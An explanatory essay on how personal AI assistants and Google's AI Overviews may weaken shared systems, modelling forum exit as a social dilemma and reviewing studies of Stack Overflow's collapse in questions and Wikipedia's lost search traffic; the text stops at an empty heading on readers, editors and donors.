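# Personal AI Assistants and the Erosion of Shared Systems

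## How sensible individual choices can wear down a shared system

A personal AI assistant is a program that answers questions or does tasks for one user, who talks to it in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Some assistants, called agents, also act by themselves, for instance by sending messages, filling in forms, writing code or buying things. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study from Google DeepMind, reserves the term "advanced AI assistants" for systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf.

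People used to turn to shared systems, such as help forums, encyclopedias, free software, public offices and open marketplaces, for much of what they now ask of an assistant. A shared system is a source, service or market whose value to each user depends on what other users put into it or take out of it. Using an assistant can be the best choice for each person and still weaken a system they all rely on.

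Take someone whose dishwasher stops and shows an error code. Ten years ago this person might have described the fault on a repair forum and waited a day for a stranger's reply. The reply stayed on the web, where anyone with the same error code could later read it for free. Today the same person asks an assistant and gets an answer in seconds, but nobody else sees it. One missing question does the forum no noticeable harm, but if most owners do the same, the forum gets few new questions, the people who enjoyed answering leave, and there is no public record of the faults in next year's dishwashers. Developers train assistants on public writing like these forum posts, so in time the assistant may have less information to draw on too.

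The choice is now an everyday one. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of December 2026 that relays Bloomberg. In February the figure was 900 million. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a digest of an interview with an OpenAI product lead, reports that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, by OpenAI's own definition of such queries. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February, most often to look for information, and that 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Frequent use appears to be growing, but surveys disagree about how common it is. Pew counted 24% of adults as daily users, whereas Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling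 by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which only 8% used AI at least six days a week in March, rising to 19% by August.

### A forum in numbers

Economists use the term externality for an effect on others that the person causing it neither bears nor gets paid for. A dishwasher owner who posts a question on the forum benefits strangers, and asking an assistant instead withholds that benefit, but the owner has no reason to consider it when choosing. The forum's archive is close to being a public good, which many people can use at once without using it up and which is hard to restrict to those who pay. Public goods tend to attract too few contributions because people can use them without contributing.

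How much this matters depends on what the assistant is worth and where its worth comes from. Suppose a forum has a fixed group of members, and let x be the share who stay, from 0 (no one) to 1 (everyone). Each member who stays gets a benefit of 10x, because the forum is more useful when more people take part, minus 1 for the effort of taking part. Staying is therefore worth 10x − 1 to each member, which is 9 when everyone stays. Then an assistant arrives, and members can leave the forum for it. The table gives three possibilities.

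| Case | Worth of the assistant | Each gets if all stay | A lone leaver gets | Each gets if all leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Social dilemma | 3 + 7x | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| (b) Coordination failure | 3 + 5x | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| (c) Harmless replacement | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

In case (a), most of the assistant's value comes from the forum, perhaps because its developer keeps training it on new posts. Leaving beats staying by (3 + 7x) − (10x − 1) = 4 − 3x, which is at least 1 for any x. Everyone therefore leaves, and each member's payoff falls from 9 to 3. This is a social dilemma, because leaving is best for each person whatever the others do, yet everyone is worse off when all leave.

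In a forum of 1,000 members, the first to leave gains 1. The departure lowers x by 0.001, which reduces the payoff of each of the other 999 members by 0.01, or about 10 in total. The harm is ten times the gain, but it is spread so thinly that no single member would notice it. When a tenth of the members have left, the leavers get 9.3 each, more than the forum ever gave them, while those who stayed are down to 8. Users are therefore likely to be satisfied in the early stages of a social dilemma, so their satisfaction is weak evidence against one.

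Case (b) differs only in that the assistant gains less from the forum. Staying is now better when 10x − 1 is greater than 3 + 5x, or when more than 80% stay. If everyone stays, a lone leaver would drop from 9 to 8. If everyone has left, a lone returner would drop from 3 to −1. Both states are equilibria because nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

Which equilibrium the members end up in can depend on an accident. Suppose a free trial of the assistant draws away 15% of the members. When it ends, staying is worth 7.5 and the assistant 7.25, so people drift back. If the trial had drawn away 25%, staying would be worth 6.5 and the assistant 6.75, so the rest would leave too. The members would then be in a coordination failure, stuck in a worse equilibrium although a better one exists, because no one gains by moving alone. This is also lock-in, a state that persists after people would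 prefer another because switching takes money or effort, or benefits them only if others switch too. Economists have long argued about lock-in with earlier technologies. The members can escape if more than 80% of them return together. In the social dilemma, a joint return would not last because each member would at once gain by leaving again, so only a change in what staying or leaving is worth would help.

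In case (c), the assistant is worth 10 no matter how many people remain on the forum. Everyone leaves and ends up better off, and the forum closes because its users have a better alternative.

The social dilemma and the harmless replacement are hard to tell apart while they are happening. In both, the first person to leave moves from 9 to 10 and the forum empties, so neither a user's own experience nor falling traffic shows which one it is. They differ in whether the assistant keeps its value after the forum has gone. That may take years to become clear, because an assistant that learned from old posts can go on answering old questions well. The example also treats all members as alike, when a real forum may depend on a few people who write most of the answers, and it ignores everyone who reads without joining. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar have built a much fuller model of how shared knowledge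 can decline.

American opinion on AI somewhat resembles a social dilemma. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults thought that chatbots help their productivity and 5% that chatbots hurt it, yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years and only 16% expected it to be good. People may have other reasons for their pessimism, however. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, a concern unrelated to forums.

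### How the damage happens

The forum in the example dies because people stop contributing. An encyclopedia without new editors or a software project without bug reports would decline in the same way, though perhaps slowly, since the existing work remains useful for some time.

A system can also lose its income while people use its work more than ever. Many websites give their content away and earn money from advertising, donations or selling something extra to visitors. When an assistant passes on the content, the reader doesn't need to visit the site, so the site earns nothing from that reader. A marketplace that relies on commissions can lose income in a similar way if agents use it to find a seller and then deal with the seller directly.

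Public offices have the opposite problem from the forum's, because they suffer when too many people use them. Writing an appeal or a complaint used to take an evening, which limited how many people sent one. The time, effort or money that a request takes is called friction. Suppose an office can handle 100 letters a day and receives 90. If assistants make letters so easy to write that 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After fifty working days it reaches 1,000, and a new letter waits ten working days. Economists call this congestion, the loss each user suffers when too many people use something with limited capacity. It can happen even if every letter is justified. Friction also kept out people who had a good claim but little time or skill with words, so the extra letters are partly a gain, which has to be weighed against the delay.

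Finally, a signal can lose its meaning. Employers could once take a careful cover letter as a sign that the applicant cared enough about the job to spend an evening on it. When anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, nearly everyone sends one, and employers can no longer use it to tell who is keen. An applicant who refuses to use an assistant only looks worse than the rest. Employers must then find some other test, which may burden both sides more than the letter did. The two problems often occur together, because letters that take little effort to write also arrive in larger numbers.

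None of this would show up in a test of whether an assistant serves its user well. Gabriel and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, when they wrote that evaluations mostly test the model by itself and may miss what happens when many people use it. They warned that assistants could cause collective action problems, which include social dilemmas and coordination failures. They also thought that cooperative assistants might find common ground that people had been unable to reach.

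### The dispute over institutions

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) predicts damage on a far larger scale. It argues that AI as now designed degrades the rule of law, universities, the free press and democratic life, and is likely to destroy them. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, define an institution as the norms and values of a field such as medicine or education, which solve collective action problems by giving people familiar ways of dealing with each other. They argue that people lose expertise when they hand skilled work to AI, that automated decisions remove the moments of reflection and conflict in which an institution can change course, and that AI isolates people from one another. The opposing view is that better tools rightly replace worse ones, and that when people leave an institution, the same harmless replacement is happening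 on a larger scale. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Munger describes, but does not share, an accepted view among some Bay Area thinkers that universities are a hopelessly broken technology for producing knowledge, especially now that AI is widespread.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare AI with. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the abstract of a reply to the essay by Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School. Perlman objects that Hartzog and Silbey measure AI against institutions as they ought to work. For a person who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but they hold that AI will weaken them further, even when people use it as its makers intended. Their essay also covers more than personal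 assistants, including facial recognition and automated content moderation, and much of the harm they describe comes from institutions adopting AI themselves rather than from users leaving.

The law scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, has more sympathy with the essay but doubts its account of when the trouble began. Trust in institutions had already been falling for years, and so had their own members' commitment to roles and rules. To Horwitz, AI seems to be speeding up a decline that was already under way. If he is right, a decline that follows the spread of AI is weak evidence by itself that AI caused it, because much of it would have happened anyway.

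### Three questions for every case

Claims about institutions in general are hard to test, but a dispute about a particular forum, office or market depends on three questions that evidence can help answer: whether the system declined, whether AI caused the decline, and whether people are worse off overall.

Whether a shared system has declined depends on the measure. Posts and visits are easy to count, but a forum that loses only its repetitive questions has fewer posts and may be better as a result. An office can answer more letters than ever and still be failing its users if the wait has doubled. It is even harder to judge whether people are worse off, because the answer has to include the gains of those who use assistants as well as the losses of those who remain in the shared system, those who read without posting, and those who will need the system later. The total benefit can rise even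 if some of these people are worse off.

To estimate an assistant's effect, researchers can use a standard method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose weekly posts on a repair forum fall from 1,000 to 600 after an assistant comes out, while posts on a similar forum in a country where the assistant is unavailable fall from 1,000 to 900. This suggests that the first forum would have lost 100 posts anyway, so the estimated effect of the assistant is a loss of 300. The estimate assumes that both forums would have changed in parallel without the assistant. Researchers can check whether they did so before the release, and if they didn't, the estimate is suspect, but nobody can observe what would have happened afterwards without the assistant. The foreign forum must also be unaffected. If some of its members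 get around the block and use the assistant, the comparison hides part of the effect, and the true figure is higher than 300.

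## Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers have answered one another's questions in public since 2008. A user describes a problem, usually with a few lines of code and tags naming the programming language or tool. Other users write answers, readers vote questions and answers up or down, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Upvotes earn the writer reputation points, which show how often others found their contributions useful. Experienced users also close questions that are unclear or that repeat an earlier one.

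Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, counted 926,739 people who posted in the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About 95% of them posted fewer than ten times. Only 2.2% were regular answerers, defined as people who posted at least ten times and whose posts were at least 80% answers.

As on the repair forum, an answer on Stack Overflow could help people who had never asked the question. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German article for IT professionals, points out that they could also read other programmers' objections to the answer and perhaps a note that the fix no longer worked from version 3 on. It also gives monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database.

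| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete questions from the older months, so the true fall is probably a little steeper. Counts for recent months also shrink after they are first reported. 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-August, gave 1,304 questions for July 2026, but by late October the database showed 1,175. Even allowing for deletions, the number of new questions has fallen by more than 99% since ChatGPT came out. But it had already fallen by almost half before then, so the table alone cannot show how much of the loss is due to AI.

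### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

The best-known estimate comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum; OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT still handled poorly in early 2023.

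The study's equation treats the logarithm of a site's weekly posts as the sum of a fixed level for that site, an effect for each week shared by all the sites, and a term β that applies only to Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. The estimate of β was −0.163. Since e^−0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had about 15% fewer posts over the following six months than the trend on the other sites would suggest. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. Weekly questions and answers fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. At the earlier pace of decline, about 7,000 a year, that drop would have taken nearly three years.

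Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China got around the block and some mathematicians used ChatGPT too. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, a result only just distinguishable from chance. But Xue and colleagues (2026), using other methods in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found a larger fall in questions, averaging 14.09% and growing to 27.88% by May 2023. The site lost readers too. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) predicted its traffic from a weighted mix of other popular websites and found about a million fewer visitors a day than expected, or roughly 12%.

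Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) question the comparisons behind these figures in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They point out that when researchers compare Stack Overflow with other websites, the estimated effect of ChatGPT includes anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. They also ran their own analysis of Reddit, a large collection of discussion groups, at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Different types of group were already diverging so fast that the method often produced "effects" as large as the published ones.

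This is a good reason to be cautious about the exact percentages, but it casts less doubt on the claim that ChatGPT mattered, because the losses were largest where ChatGPT had the most training data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts about Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used languages, fell much more than average. Across 69 language tags, posts tended to fall more for languages with more projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code (a correlation of −0.45). Burtch and colleagues saw a similar pattern among topics. A change in the site's rules or design would be unlikely to cause the largest falls in the languages with the most training data.

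These estimates end in the spring of 2023, when the site was still receiving most of its earlier volume of questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend theirs because capable models had since become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, which left no unaffected sites for comparison. As a result, no controlled estimate of this kind covers the near-total collapse of 2024 to 2026.

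### Which questions disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign that ChatGPT was replacing only repetitive and careless questions in the first six months after its release. The proportions of well and badly rated posts hardly changed. Posts fell by about 22% among users with 1 to 10 earlier contributions and among those with 11 to 100, by about 15% among experts with more than 100, and by 8% among first-time posters.

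Xue and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially. Simpler and weaker questions were more likely to disappear, and the questions people did ask improved, which the team attributed to the time ChatGPT saved them. They also found the strongest effects among inexperienced users, and Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts still asking questions were increasingly old. Some of the conflict may come from what each team counted. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped users by earlier posts and included answers, whereas Burtch and colleagues looked at the age of the accounts that asked questions, and someone with an old account may rarely post.

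Longer-term data support the view that easy questions disappeared first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python from 2020 to 2025. The share of basic questions fell from a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics that already had many posts, where an assistant had plenty of examples to learn from.

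Han and colleagues take this to mean that complex, less common knowledge persists. Advanced questions did become a larger share of the total, but the total shrank so much that the site lost most of them too. If the study's Python percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions fell by about 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Basic questions would have fallen from about 37,000 to fewer than 300.

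### Why experts stop answering

A forum also needs people who can answer questions. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months, according to Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar*. Less established users tended to leave first, but high-reputation users began leaving faster after generative AI spread in 2022, and the gap steadily closed. Ching attributes this to "signal compression", in which a good answer no longer shows that its author spent years learning the subject. Because anyone can produce something similar with AI, experts get less recognition for the effort and stop making it. Cover letters lost their value as a signal in the same way, but here the people who could send the strongest signal withdraw.

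The dates on which people left don't show why they left, however. A simpler explanation is that experts had fewer questions to answer and fewer readers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that this is why experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions.

Kim and colleagues' results also fit signal compression only partly. In the year after ChatGPT's release, people who had mostly asked questions began to write more answers, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. Askers accepted a smaller share of these answers than before and a larger share of those from regular answerers, who were writing fewer. If expertise had become invisible, the two groups' answers should have been accepted at about the same rate. Askers could apparently still tell good answers from merely plausible ones, at least in 2023. Ching's account remains possible, because the study has no comparison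 site and experts may feel unappreciated even when a larger share of their answers is accepted.

### Why Reddit did not follow

Programmers also ask for help on Reddit, and Burtch and colleagues found no decline in its developer communities on the same topics over the same months. They attribute this to what they call social fabric. People use Stack Overflow almost entirely to exchange information, whereas members of the Reddit communities also chat, share experiences and get to know each other, which an assistant can't fully replace.

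Ibrahim and Zaki confirmed on a wider scale that posting on Reddit held steady, but they did not confirm why. They compared 26 groups where people seek facts or instructions, such as legal advice and technical support, with 90 hobby groups, such as knitting and houseplants. Posts in the advice groups rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby groups in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones. Using detection software, they estimated that the share of such posts had grown by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice groups than in the hobby groups by 2024–25. That is probably too little to hide even the smallest fall that earlier studies had reported for Reddit, although the less favorable ends of the error margins don't quite rule out such a fall.

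People in these advice groups mainly want information, yet they kept posting. This suggests that sociability is not the only reason people keep posting, though it may still be part of the explanation, since a legal advice group on Reddit may be more sociable than Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki could not determine which kinds of group are better protected, because the kinds had been diverging for years. Reddit's later figures are also hard to interpret, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in 2024 and began to show AI summaries above its search results. Still, Reddit shows that people with access to an assistant do not necessarily stop asking one another for help.

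### Older troubles and private conversations

*Stack overflow is almost dead*, an article in the software developer newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, dates the start of the decline to around 2014. That earlier trend can account for only a small part of the decline after November 2022. Between March 2014 and November 2022, the number of questions the site received each month fell by an average of about 940 per month. At that rate, it would have received about 66,000 questions in September 2026. If it had instead kept losing the same percentage each month, it would have received about 82,000. It received 969. Extrapolating over four years is crude, and past some point a forum's decline can reinforce itself, but for the older trend to explain the drop, it would have had to steepen enormously just as a substitute appeared.

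Another explanation is strict moderation. Many newcomers found the site unfriendly, and 虎嗅网 reports that from 2014 on, users closed or downvoted nearly half of new users' questions. This kept the archive free of repetition but made asking unpleasant. Strict moderation can't explain the timing of the collapse, because it was in force for years before 2022, but it may well explain the speed. People who had put up with the site because there was nowhere better to ask had good reason to leave once they could ask an assistant even the most basic question without being criticized. On this view, ChatGPT caused the collapse and the site's culture made it worse, and a friendlier forum might have kept more of its members, as Reddit did.

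Some questions had already moved to private channels. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes how, from around 2020, programmers joined chat groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking was more relaxed. The larger move since then has been to AI assistants. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that in the site's own surveys, the share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. *Coding Alone?* followed individual developers on GitHub and found that their output had become less closely tied to their part in public reviews, comments and discussions. People can get as much work done as before, or more, while leaving less of a public record.

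Many of the missing questions are therefore now asked out of public view. Others are never asked, because an assistant built into the programming tool fixes the error first. This makes little difference to the individual programmer. But in KIberblick's example, five members of a team each ask an assistant about the same fault and get five slightly different answers, and the sixth person has to start again. Nobody else can correct a wrong answer, either. Some of the knowledge survives in the chat records, but these belong to the companies that run the assistants. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues see this as a shift of knowledge from public to private hands, which could also give the companies with the most users an advantage over competitors.

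### Are programmers worse off?

The company behind Stack Overflow denies that the forum's decline is a loss of knowledge. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces its reply of October 29, in which the head of community argues that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". Assistants learned from the site's answers and now pass them on in another form. In the company's latest survey, 64% of respondents said they visit less often for simple questions, though developers also reported asking more advanced ones and using the site to check AI-generated answers. The company has opened a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents exchange and verify solutions, and it sells Stack Internal, which organizes a firm's own knowledge for employees and agents. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*,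 chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar says that "Stack is far from dead" and that few critics know the reality of the business.

That may be true of the business. Techzine notes that the owners reported revenue growth even as the number of questions fell. But a company can prosper by selling an old archive and new services while its public forum empties, so revenue doesn't show whether programmers still contribute to the forum. The survey is also weak evidence about people who have left, because it recruits largely from the site's own users. It drew more than 30,000 respondents in 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), compared with 89,184 in 2023. The company has also been too optimistic before, predicting in a 2023 post about its traffic that AI tools would lead to a surge of new questions and bring more people to the site.

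Most programmers are probably better off for now. An assistant can solve most of the problems that once filled the forum in seconds. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) reviews research showing that even early versions of ChatGPT could match or beat the site's answers on some tasks, such as fixing compiler errors, although the paper argues that answers from the crowd still matter. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite randomized trials in which AI made programmers more productive. But beginners who learned by reading other people's threads lose out, as does anyone who relies on free public answers. No study described here adds up these gains and losses, since nearly all of them count posts, visits or votes rather than problems solved.

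The effect on new software is harder to judge. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma of the Wharton School reports that routine questions appear to have moved to AI tools while more novel problems still need human expertise. An assistant trained on 15 years of public answers about Python may be much less able to answer questions about a tool released last month. If it needs new answers from programmers, the forum's decline resembles the social dilemma in the earlier example. But an agent can also read the tool's documentation and source code, then write and test a solution. If that is enough, something better has replaced Stack Overflow.

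Researchers could look for harm from the loss of the forum by testing assistants on equally difficult problems in old and new software, including tools released after people had almost stopped posting public questions. New tools have always been harder to get help with, so researchers should also compare how long programmers waited for a working answer about a new tool in 2015 with how long it takes them with an assistant now. If people get stuck for longer than they used to, or if assistants stay unreliable on a new tool long after its release, the loss of the forum is doing harm. An AI developer could test the link more directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with recent public questions and answers and one without, and comparing how well they handle new software. If the two did equally well, assistants would no longer need the forum, though people who read it still might.

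## Wikipedia and search engines that answer the question themselves

Volunteers have been writing Wikipedia since 2001, and the Wikimedia Foundation, a charity funded mainly by donations, runs the site. The volunteers and donors come largely from Wikipedia's readers, most of whom arrive through a search engine. In May 2024 Google began showing its US users AI Overviews, which are summaries that its AI writes from web pages and usually places above the search results. Someone who wants to know when a treaty was signed can now read the date on Google's page without opening the Wikipedia article it may have come from.

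Many Wikipedians fear that AI answers will reduce visits, that fewer visits will mean fewer editors and donors, and that the articles will get worse with fewer editors. There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits, but much less that Wikipedia has lost editors or donors as a result, and its articles seem to have improved so far. The change also came about differently than at Stack Overflow, where programmers chose to ask an assistant instead of the forum. Google showed the answer to everyone who searched.

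### What AI Overviews did to Wikipedia's traffic

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search engine visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German or French articles on the same subjects. The comparison relies on the timing of Google's AI Overviews, which Americans got by default in May 2024 and readers in the European Union got only in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The study used Wikimedia's monthly counts from December 2023 to December 2024 for 499,927 English-German pairs of articles and 530,873 English-French pairs.

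| Articles | Monthly search visits per article, Dec 2023 – Apr 2024 | Monthly search visits per article, May – Dec 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, paired with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, paired with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search visits to the English articles fell by 15.7%, but visits to the German ones fell by 10.8% without any overviews, perhaps partly because people look things up less in summer than in winter. Dividing the share of visits that remained in English (84.3%) by the share that remained in German (89.2%) gives about 0.945, so English traffic was 5.45% lower than the German trend would suggest. The French comparison gives a fall of 4.82%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the effect of the overviews look about three times as large.

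The study reaches these figures with a difference-in-differences equation much like the one del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used for Stack Overflow. The estimates of β, the change in visits to English articles from May 2024 on relative to the other language, were −0.0561 against German and −0.0494 against French. The equation uses visits rather than their logarithms, so popular articles count for more, which suits a question about total traffic. After the launch, the paired English articles received roughly 1.85 billion search visits a month, and the average of the two estimates implies that they would otherwise have received about 100 million more. Wikipedia may have lost further page views, since people who arrive from Google often follow links to other articles.

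These percentages understate the effect on readers who see an overview. They average over many people who never saw one, because most of English Wikipedia's readers live outside the United States, some use other search engines, and Google shows overviews for only some searches. If the whole loss had fallen on American readers, their search visits would have dropped by about 13%. Their actual drop was probably smaller, since Google extended the overviews to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024. How often overviews appear also varies widely by search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found one on 13.7% of trending searches but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions, which are the kind an encyclopedia is likely to answer.

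The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. English and German traffic moved closely together in the five months before the launch, and when Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested a false launch date of March 2024, they found no significant effect. But the languages had already diverged slightly in some months. The result stops being statistically significant if they could have drifted apart for other reasons in each month after the launch by more than 40% of the largest monthly shift before it, or 35% in the French comparison. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider this a considerable margin, though it rests on only five months of pre-launch data. A comparison with Japanese articles, using data through July 2024, gave a much larger fall of 16.5%. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, cite about 15% as the study's estimate, evidently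 from an earlier version. The estimates would also include anything else that affected mainly English readers in those months, such as a faster spread of chatbots.

Google disputes the referral metric, the count of visits from search engines, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). It had rejected the broader charge a year earlier. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that the company still sent billions of clicks to the web every day. Social Media Today quotes Google's statement that total clicks from its ordinary results had been "relatively stable year-over-year" and that their average quality had increased. Wikipedia could still lose visits while the total stayed stable, because people may search more often or click on different sites. But a stable total would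 make the overviews look less like a threat to the web as a whole.

### An experiment with hidden overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test the effect on all websites. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension that could alter the results page. For two weeks in early 2026, one randomly chosen group saw Google as usual. For another group, the extension removed every overview and moved the links up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

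Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the overview clicked on an average of 0.38 links to outside websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people who could not. With the overview, 72% of searches ended without such a click, compared with 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which is consistent with the overviews causing the difference. A revised analysis puts the loss of clicks at 39.8%. Averaged over all searches, the original figures amount to a loss of roughly 16%, close to the 13% calculated above for American visits to Wikipedia, although the two studies took place more than a year apart.

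The experiment also provides evidence against Google's defense. People who saw overviews did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. The remaining clicks were not more valuable either. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that people spent no longer on the websites they opened and were no less likely to leave at once. But two weeks may be too short for people to develop new search habits, and the study left out phones.

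Links inside the overviews do little to replace the lost visits, accounting for only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined a month of browsing by 900 US adults and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to an overview. Position seems to matter. In the experiment, overviews at the top of the page almost halved clicks, from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while those lower down had no measurable effect. But Google may place overviews lower for some kinds of question than for others, so moving them down might not restore all the clicks.

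As many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 led to no website, according to an estimate reported by UCLA Anderson Review. This share is widely quoted as a measure of the problem, but AI is responsible for only part of it. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of the searches that triggered no AI overview also ended without a click to another site, because people gave up, rephrased the search or found what they needed on the page.

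More surprisingly, people seemed to gain little in return. Those who had spent two weeks without overviews rated the quality of the results and the ease of finding information just as highly as those who had seen them. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, describes a second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, which, according to its title, also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users. A survey at the end of two weeks may miss benefits that are useful but not memorable, such as saving ten seconds on a search. Still, many programmers who left Stack Overflow clearly valued the help they got instead, and there is no comparable evidence for the overviews.

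### Which sites lose readers

People who start using a separate chatbot also search less. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, tracked desktop browsing in 2,041 households that began using chatbots around 2023, and compared early adopters with those who had not yet started. From about 20 weeks after adoption, households made over 20% fewer traditional searches than before. Visits to the most popular websites held steady, but visits to smaller sites fell significantly. Wikipedia had no significant loss of visits, while Stack Overflow had a pronounced drop.

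These data end in 2023, when most chatbots couldn't search the web or link to their sources. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) used data up to 2024 and found that people visited a wider range of websites after they started using a chatbot. Both findings can be true, because someone may visit a wider range of sites but go to small ones less often. Together, though, they make it doubtful that chatbots simply keep people away from the rest of the web.

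Reddit appears to have gained from AI Overviews. Google excludes pages with adult content from the overviews but not from its ordinary results, so Zhang and colleagues compared 70,683 general Reddit communities with 34,329 adult ones. After Google extended the overviews to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%. The increase in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those people read mainly for information. The number of new posts did not clearly change. Ibrahim and Zaki's warning about Reddit groups that were already growing apart is also relevant here, although these two sets of communities had moved in parallel before the change.

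Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit often does not rank near the top of Google's ordinary results but is one of the sources that AI overviews cite most, so an overview can bring it readers who would not otherwise have found it. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, and an overview pushes its link further down the page. An overview is also a better substitute for looking up a date or definition on Wikipedia than for reading a long Reddit conversation about what it is like to live in Paris. Pew Research Center found that links to Wikipedia are somewhat more common in AI summaries than in standard search results, but these links evidently don't make up for the visits Wikipedia loses.

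Reddit's advantage may not last. Google has since introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask the search engine follow-up questions. After its worldwide release in August 2025, the experience-based communities' extra gain in comments disappeared, and their extra gain in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%. Agarwal and Sen also assigned a third group of users to AI Mode and saw even fewer clicks to outside sites. That comparison is only suggestive, because many people in the group dropped out or found ways around AI Mode, apparently because a good number of them preferred a page of links.

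### Readers, editors and donors

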